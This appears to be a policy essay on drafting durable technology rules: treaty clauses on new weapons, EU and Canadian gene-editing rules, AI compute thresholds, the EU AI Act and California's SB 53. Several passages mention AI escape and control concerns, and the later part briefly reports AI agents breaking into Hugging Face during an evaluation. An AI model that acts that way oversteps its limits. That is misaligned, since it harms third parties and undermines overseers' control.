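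*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats the 2019 vote as an important act of cooperation at a time when governments were accusing each other of violations. The vote did not settle who had used the chemicals.

### Missile defence on "other physical principles"

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 because each feared that the other might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down incoming missiles. The treaty allowed each country only a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. Under Article V, neither could develop, test or deploy a missile defense system based at sea, in the air or in space, or one that moved on land.

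Article II of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and added that it was "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job. Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, provided that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss specific limits on them and adopt any limits by amending the treaty.

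In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence, including lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty permitted the testing and development of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty's definition of an "ABM system" listed the components of 1972, so a laser was not one and Article V did not apply to it. If the definition had already included future devices, he said, Statement D would have had no purpose.

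The treaty's chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected this reading. On the traditional view, the word "currently" showed that the three components were only examples, so the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers too. Statement D still had a purpose, because it dealt with lasers at the fixed land sites, where the treaty allowed some defences and might otherwise have allowed new kinds of device.

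Nobody in this dispute doubted that lasers worked on a different physical principle, and the drafters had foreseen such technologies. But Statement D called for talks without saying what each side could do until the talks succeeded. The two sides could raise compliance questions in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, but it could not give binding answers, so each government had to interpret the text for itself.

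Within days Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating and ratification records and concluded in 1987 that they did not support the broad reading, and Congress then restricted money for tests that depended on that reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. The clause gave opponents of the broad reading their best argument but included no means of settling the dispute, and domestic politics held the programme to the narrow reading for most of that time.

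### Balloons and other new methods

Governments tried to regulate unknown weapons long before lasers. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states agreed to a five-year ban on launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". The American delegate William Crozier had argued for the time limit because balloons could not yet hit a target accurately, and a more precise weapon might shorten wars.

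The declaration's wording fit later technology very well. The Wright brothers flew an aeroplane four years later, and dropping a bomb from one is plainly a method similar to dropping it from a balloon. The declaration lapsed in 1905, before anyone had used an aeroplane in war. States renewed it in 1907, to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. Germany, France, Russia, Japan and Italy did not sign the renewal. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand over Libya, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities.

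The 1899 clause therefore failed because it was short-lived and some states did not sign it. No court had to decide what "similar nature" meant, so the episode offers little evidence about how well the phrase would have worked.

The 1907 conference also adopted a rule on effects. The attack or bombardment of undefended towns was already illegal in land war, and delegates added the words "by whatever means" to extend the ban to attacks from the air. All the great powers accepted that rule. It had a hidden assumption of the kind Kaminski describes, because an undefended town meant one that an approaching army could simply enter. Aeroplanes could attack cities far behind the front, which no army was in a position to enter, so the word "undefended" did not suit air attack even though "by whatever means" covered it.

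Crootof and Ard describe a similar failure at sea. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. Submarines had no room for these people and relied on staying hidden, and navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War. Many governments also prefer narrow weapons treaties because a broad clause might later forbid a weapon they want.

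### Gene editing in Europe and Canada

Crop rules allow a closer comparison, because the EU and Canada faced the same change of form with different kinds of rule. The EU's 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism by how it was made, as one whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. Canada's rule depends on the plant's characteristics instead. Its regulator reviews a "plant with novel traits", meaning one with a characteristic that is new to that species in Canada and could affect safety, however the breeder produced it.

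Neither rule refers to a purpose. The European rule applies only to a set of techniques, although its wording sounds general, and the Canadian rule is close to technology-neutral.

The European directive exempted mutagenesis, which breeders had used for decades. They expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause thousands of random mutations, and keep the useful plants. Gene editing arrived about ten years after the directive. An enzyme cuts the DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair often leaves a small change like those that occur in nature. Because this also produces mutations, a French farmers' union and other groups asked the courts whether the exemption covered gene editing.

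In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not. The judges held that the exemption was only for methods with a long record of safe use, and that newer methods might carry similar risks to the older forms of genetic modification. Six months earlier the court's own adviser, the advocate general, had read the exemption more generously. The two systems now treated the same plants as follows:

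| Plant | European Union after 2018 | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates a herbicide, made with chemicals that cause random mutations | Exempt from the main GMO rules | Safety review if the trait is new to the species |
| Tolerates a herbicide, made by gene editing | GMO rules | Safety review if the trait is new to the species |
| Has a small edit that creates no novel trait | GMO rules | No special review |

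The Canadian results are more consistent if risk comes from what a plant does. *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009) cites several reports in which the US National Research Council reached that view of risk, including one which found that genetic engineering "presents no new categories of risk compared to conventional methods". The European rule can be defended because a regulator can know the method before anyone knows the risk, and because some shoppers care about the method itself.

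The European rule is also hard to enforce. In 2019 the EU's network of GMO laboratories reported that a test may detect a small known edit but cannot prove that it came from editing rather than a natural mutation. Canada can test for a trait, but developers there must first judge whether the trait is "novel", and many complained that they could not tell. In 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency issued new guidance clarifying that gene editing does not by itself make a plant novel.

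The European Commission proposed a separate law on new genomic techniques in July 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. Under the text, plants with limited changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding are exempt from most GMO rules, though seed sellers must label them. Other edited plants stay under GMO law, as do all plants edited to tolerate herbicides, however small the change.

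Under the new law, regulation therefore still depends first on the technique, then on the resulting DNA and, for some plants, the trait. The law does not apply until two years after it enters into force, so the 2018 ruling still governs edited crops in 2026.

### Interpretation and verification

A purpose clause needs someone with authority to interpret it. The Dutch criminal code forbade the theft of a "good", a word its drafters wrote with solid objects in mind. In 1921, after a dentist had stopped his electricity meter to get free power, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that electricity was a good. As Leenes describes the reasoning, the provision protected people's assets, and electricity is an asset because people can control it, transfer it and put a value on it. The code could cover electricity because a court could extend it and the parties had to accept the ruling, whereas the missile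 treaty had no such court.

Crootof and Ard note that drafters can name an interpreter in advance. The treaty that set up the World Trade Organization, for example, lets only two of the organization's governing bodies adopt interpretations that bind all members. Bennett Moses relied on government agencies to interpret statutes, because American courts in 2007 usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The US Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an American agency that stretches an old law to fit a new technology can now be less sure that courts will uphold its reading. A legislature can still expressly give an agency the power to interpret a statute.

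Someone must also be able to check what people are doing, because intentions can't be observed directly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a purpose clause much like the one for chemicals, banning germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

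This comparison somewhat overstates how well inspection works. Germs are easier to hide than tonnes of nerve agent, and the inspectors could count only what governments declared, which did not include the Novichoks. But inspectors can compare a government's stated purpose with quantities, declarations and what they find on site visits.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that European specialists in AI policy, asked in 2024 what would keep the EU's AI Act up to date, rated enforcement resources and powers to update the law above a technology-neutral definition of AI. Eighteen people rated each factor from 1 to 5, for a maximum total of 90. Enforcement resources scored 80, powers to update the law 71, and the neutral definition 65, with less agreement about the definition. One respondent wrote, "We need very competent authorities that can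 both enforce and advise." These are opinions from a small group with almost nobody from industry, and the Act had barely begun to operate.

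## Training compute as a proxy for what an AI model can do

The EU's AI Act, like the rules on nanomaterials, uses a proxy that can be measured early. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Counting the operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little as the model works through its data. A developer can work out from the machines how many operations that takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. In a week that comes to

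312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over five weeks, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so training runs take longer or need more chips.

The developer can also calculate the total from the design of the model. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the European threshold. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they know the rough total in advance.

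Deciding which computation to count is harder. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of text, then improve it with further training on chosen tasks and examples. The AI Act's preamble counts every activity meant to make the model more capable before its release, including the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. They argued that the known scaling laws described only pre-training, and that the later stages usually added around 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Counting those stages would also require companies that adapt someone else's model to recalculate the total each time. However, they also noted that the later stages, despite usually adding so little to the count, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

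### Why lawmakers chose it

In 2020 researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. Such patterns, called scaling laws, gave companies a reason to spend more on training. They also gave lawmakers a number, training compute, that rose with a model's ability.

Compute also has practical advantages that Heim and Koessler set out in detail. It is cheap to calculate. A regulator can check it against the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips, without learning how the developer built the model. It costs money, so a high enough line leaves out universities and small firms without any separate test of size. And Heim and Koessler argue that it is hard to evade:

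1. For a given design and training method, more compute produces a more capable model.
2. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the line therefore gets a weaker model.
3. A weaker model is less dangerous, so the evasion does what the rule was meant to do.

The European particle count lacks this protection, since a manufacturer could reduce a powder from 51 to 49 percent nanoscale particles without noticeably changing how it behaves. But the argument about compute holds only for a given design and training method, and developers keep changing both.

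Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some state laws still use the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same compute threshold. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

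### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm". They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter. Developers whose models crossed a compute threshold would have to produce information, for example by notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The results would then help to decide which safeguards the developer needs. A health service uses age in the same way when it invites everyone over fifty for cancer screening and then uses the results to help decide who needs treatment.

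The European and American rules mostly fit this advice. Under the AI Act, a company whose model is above the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The steps it must take to reduce the risks depend on what it finds.

When a compute threshold is used as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has some tests and paperwork to do, and the regulator can then leave the model alone. But nobody has to report or test a dangerous model below the threshold, so the later stages cannot correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler accepted that some models with little compute could be dangerous and thought that other laws would cover part of that risk. They also expected the link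 between compute and risk to weaken gradually, leaving time to adjust the threshold.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and tools

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers build such models by taking a pre-trained model and adding reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

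Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's o1-high with GPT-4o, its probable starting point. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

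The Chinese company DeepSeek is a clearer case because it published enough for outsiders to estimate its training compute. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a version called R1-Zero, which took about a fifth more compute. During that stage, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. The total was about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, did about as well as o1 on the same competition.

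The gap in the count might have closed by itself as developers spent more compute on reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and a tenth of that on reinforcement learning, for a total of 5.5 × 10²⁵. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten raises the total to 10²⁶, and another tenfold increase raises it to 5.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI reported that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so the totals under laws that include it should eventually reflect the gains. Heim and Koessler's narrower count would never have reflected them.

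Other kinds of compute aren't counted at all. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Meta used the method for the smaller Llama 4 models. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student, although much of what the student learned came from the teacher's training. Distillation also undermines the argument about evasion, because a developer can stay under the threshold without producing a much weaker model.

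A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. A reasoning model tends to do better when it spends more time on a problem, and that extra computation happens while someone is using the model. The software around the model matters too. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to a programmer's tools and files, which makes it far more useful for programming without any additional training.

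During this shift, the best score on Epoch AI's combined index of tests grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Meanwhile, more pre-training was no longer improving models as much as it once had. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times more pre-training and that the company then quietly retired the model. AI development was already changing when, as Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, lawmakers in several jurisdictions were about to enact or revise laws that assumed bigger pre-training runs were the path to more capable AI.

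### How fast the line ages

Even without new kinds of training, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. A single test cannot show this over several years, because the strongest models soon answer nearly all of its questions correctly. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between a model's ability *C* and a test's difficulty *D*:

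score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability on that test. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once gives an ability for every model. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60, and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The researchers then related ability to training compute *F*:

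C = k ln F + b.

Here *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* covers everything else, chiefly better methods. Comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models separates the two. Meta trained the models in each family in the same way at different sizes, so differences in ability within a family should come from compute. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep ability constant, ln F must then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, every year.

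At that rate, the time *t* before an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP can be had for 10²⁵ is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. The tenfold gap between the Californian and European lines is thus worth little more than a year of progress. Biden's order set its line in October 2023. If the sixfold rate held for the next three years, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10²⁶ model of 2023 with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

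The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because *k* is hard to pin down:

| Llama models used to estimate *k* | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 20 months |
| Llama 1 | 5 times | 17 months |
| Average of all three | 6 times | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range of estimates runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. They also had to assume that the rate is the same for small and large training runs. Some of the apparent saving may be compute that developers moved from training to run time, since the formula counts only training compute. That matters for judging how much cheaper AI is becoming overall, but a regulator whose threshold counts only training compute has the same problem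 whether the compute was saved or moved.

### Claude models below the line

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped establish the scaling laws in 2020, disclosed this in December 2026 and credited fast algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports his view that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

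Omitting reinforcement learning does not explain the low totals. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said on X that the figure includes training after pre-training. Californian officials could count every operation their law covers and still find these models below its threshold.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did exceed 10²⁶. If he is right, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer under California's law, which imposes duties on a company once it has trained a single model above that threshold. But the law requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a model below it that advances the frontier without having to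 publish a report, though it might well publish one anyway.

The original post expresses more concern about treaties. Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, on the theory that dangerous models need them. As the compute needed to train equally capable models falls, smaller and more numerous clusters become sufficient, and inspectors would have to find those too.

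### Too many models

A compute threshold can also fail by covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold. It projects that the total compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, assumes that 30 to 40 percent of it will go into training models for release, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023.

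In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and 2 with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The number of companies would be smaller. Some of the models would fall outside European law, for example because nobody offered them in Europe, but companies that modify a covered model might acquire duties too. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

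The forecast uses public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude models. If that is true of other companies, fewer models will cross the compute thresholds than Kumar and Manning expect. Regulators would then have less work, but only because they would miss more of the capable models.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of models covered then stays steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But a model that was dangerous enough to examine one year may fall outside the rule the next because someone else has trained a bigger one. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

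No single compute threshold can keep covering both the same level of ability and a steady number of models. To cover the same ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall about sixfold after a year, to 1.7 × 10²⁵. To cover a steady number of models, it would have to rise with the largest training runs, which have grown four to five times a year, to at least 4 × 10²⁶. The two thresholds would be more than twenty times apart after one year, and the gap would keep widening. Heim and Koessler foresaw pressure to both raise and lower the threshold, and expected regulators to update it and add other measures.

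### A lower line for large developers

One response is to lower the compute threshold and apply it only to large companies. A bill written by Anthropic that circulated in the US Congress in October 2026 set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on 30 November that the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more, and that rich companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

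If Kaplan's figures are right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed compute threshold, and some of those advanced the frontier. That would make the comparison with 10²⁷ misleading. Sacks's "eventually" is better supported, because Kumar and Manning also forecast that the number of models above 10²⁵ will grow several times over. His main concern, though, is the cost to small firms, and a test of company size would largely address it. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies".

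A size limit might work like California's revenue test, but that test would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. It could also miss a small company that trains a very capable model with an efficient method or distils one from a larger model. R1-Zero would fall below even the lower compute threshold, whatever the size of its developer.

### Limits on loss, and tests of ability

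In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Laboratories would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods.

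But loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because the companies measure loss on different texts and the tests ran under different settings, but the three Claude models came from one developer. METR, an independent evaluator, found a different mismatch, in which OpenAI's loss has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured ability.

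Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training alone could encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment and safety risks. A binding rule based on a proxy can change the technology, because developers have a reason to improve whatever the proxy doesn't measure.

Tests of a model's abilities measure what lawmakers care about more directly than training compute does. Kaplan wants to test what a finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring, and to measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. A rule based on these tests would cover a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train, provided that somebody tested it.

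The main weakness of relying on tests is that someone must first decide which of the many thousands of models to test. The developer or regulator needs a measurement that is easy to make for that decision, and Heim and Koessler proposed compute. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model only once there is something to test. Testing carries risks too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California's AI safety law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

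A legal threshold set as a score on a named test would also become outdated, because strong models soon reach the top scores on most tests. A combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues lasts longer but can hide a specialised ability. They found that some Claude models did better on a programming test, and worse on a test of locating photographs, than their overall ability predicted. An average could likewise hide an unusual ability to break into computers. Tests find only the abilities somebody thought to test, with the tools that existed at the time.

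Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the count of operations for better methods. It is a better proxy in principle, but the adjustment is guesswork. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that two years of progress in methods would multiply the count by 36, but their range allows a multiplier anywhere from 1 to 2,500.

### Rules for the company instead of the model

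Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that the trigger for regulation should be a feature of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Epoch AI also lists organisation-level regulation as an option, because it avoids disputes about which kinds of compute count. Such a trigger would still cover a company that switched from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or to a method nobody has invented yet, because the company and its budget would be the same.

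Rules that apply to a whole company also suit risks that come from a laboratory's work as a whole. A developer may run thousands of copies of an unreleased model to help build the next one, and no single training run would show how far that has gone. In November 2026, a report for California's governor recommended giving the state authority to cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also mentions proposals to limit the share of its compute that a company may use for research and development. Regulators would then use compute to measure a company's activity, which inspectors could compare with its stock of chips, and would not have to infer from it what a particular model can do. They would still need to distinguish research from ordinary service to customers, since the same chips can do both.

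A conglomerate can dispute which of its budgets count toward an AI spending threshold, and falling costs weaken a fixed spending threshold much as they weaken a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a company spending well below the threshold can soon afford to build what only the largest companies could when lawmakers set it. The rule would miss that company, which would probably trail the largest companies by a year or two at most. That may be long enough for evaluators to learn what such models can do, but only if the largest companies' results are made public.

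Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further for hacking could escape all of these rules. The extra training might take a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP, the person has almost no research budget, and the original developer tested the model before it was changed. Heim and Koessler thought it impractical for regulators to recount the compute each time someone adapts a model. Repeating safety tests on every adaptation would be no easier for the developer.

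## When duties begin: rules written for released products

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but most of the duties that depend on the estimate start only when the company puts the model on the market. Lawmakers took that starting point from product safety law, where it works well. A toy maker checks a toy against the safety rules before selling it. When the toy goes on sale, it is finished, its maker knows how children will use it, and no child has yet been exposed to its risks.

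AI models often meet none of these conditions. Developers keep changing a model after release, customers find uses for it that nobody planned, and a model that can operate other computers may do damage while its developer is still testing it. The Foresight drafters expected that last problem with replicators, so they wrote their main rule for the design stage. European lawmakers first wrote rules for finished products, then moved some duties earlier. California's lawmakers wrote duties for unreleased models from the start, but their law did not require a report when such a model caused trouble.

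### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their behaviour, and it listed others as high-risk, including choosing among job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can get credit. Before selling a system for a high-risk use, a company would have to assess its risks, document how it worked and make sure people could oversee it. Companies would also have to make clear that their chatbots were machines, but most other AI would carry no new duties.

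A system's category depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intended, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The test is easy to apply to a program that sorts CVs, because its provider advertises it to personnel departments. The program is therefore high-risk, and the provider knows which mistakes to look for, such as marking down women.

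A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense, because the same model may sort CVs in one office and write birthday poems in another. Lawyers could read the draft in three ways, and all of them worked badly. If the model had no intended purpose, it escaped the high-risk rules. If its purpose was everything it could do, its developer had to assess every use on the list without knowing the customers or the settings. If the customer's purpose counted, the duties fell on the customer, which might be a small firm that had built a recruitment tool on the model and could not see how the developer had trained it.

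### From uses to models

Officials noticed the problem before most of the public had heard of such models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and in late 2021 the member states' governments discussed a clause that would have kept general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone gave them a regulated purpose. Over the next year, the governments moved towards covering these systems.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, EU governments adopted a common position on the AI Act that general-purpose systems should meet the high-risk requirements if people might use them for high-risk purposes. They left the details to the Commission. A provider could avoid these requirements if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith, even though the instructions did not control what people did with the model.

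ChatGPT changed the politics more than the legal analysis. Millions of people were using one product for schoolwork, medical questions and computer code, and legislators could hardly finish an AI law that barely covered it. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the models underneath such products. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy objected, arguing that the risk lay in applications of AI and that model developers should follow codes of conduct. Their argument is fair for recruitment, where the harm depends on what an employer does with a ranking of candidates, but weaker for a hazard that a model brings to every application, such as skill at breaking into computers.

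In December 2023, negotiators agreed to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The chapter applies to a model regardless of what anyone builds on it. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, give the companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have additional, heavier duties. The Act also keeps its list of high-risk uses, so a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model comes under both sets of rules.

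### Agents and the missing purpose

An AI agent is a program in which a model works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission may consider a model's autonomy and its tools when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold poses a systemic risk, so the chapter on models fits agents fairly well.

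The list of high-risk uses fits general-purpose agents badly because it still depends on purpose. Suppose a bakery owner asks such an agent to fill a vacancy, and it advertises the job, reads forty applications and sends her the best five. Filtering job applications is on the high-risk list, but the agent's developer did not sell it for recruitment and may have forbidden that use. Under the final Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. On that reading, the baker would need a risk management system and technical documents for software she cannot inspect. She could reply that she asked for an employee and never chose a method. If a court agreed with her and also accepted that the developer had excluded recruitment, nobody would have the provider's duties.

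### Models that stay inside the company

The chapter on models also depends on release. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A separate article exempts research, testing and development before sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions are reasonable, because without them a university would need paperwork for every experiment, and a developer would have to complete a risk assessment before running the tests that the assessment depends on.

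The Commission softened the exemption in its July 2025 guidelines. In its view, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout that life. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training ends.

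The EU's code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published the same month, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to run lighter checks at chosen points during development and to give the Commission a full report by release. They also agree to protect unreleased models against theft, including a model's attempts to copy itself out of the company. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

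These duties all depend on a model's release, even those that apply during training. For example, a company might train two models, sell model A to the public, and keep model B, which is stronger, to help its own engineers design the next one. The rules would cover model A from the start of its training, but they might never cover model B.

The Act's preamble narrows this gap by exempting a developer's own model only when the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If model B writes the software behind a chatbot that the company sells, a regulator could argue that the model is essential to a service. The company could answer that the Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it to others, and that a preamble cannot override an article. The Commission has been able to fine model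 developers only since August 2026, so the courts have had little chance to decide between these readings.

### What California requires before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Handing it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. Deployment triggers a public transparency report, but several duties start without it:

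- A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework has to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used internally will get round human oversight.
- The same developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential.
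- Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the relevant authority.

Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and the Attorney General enforces them, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

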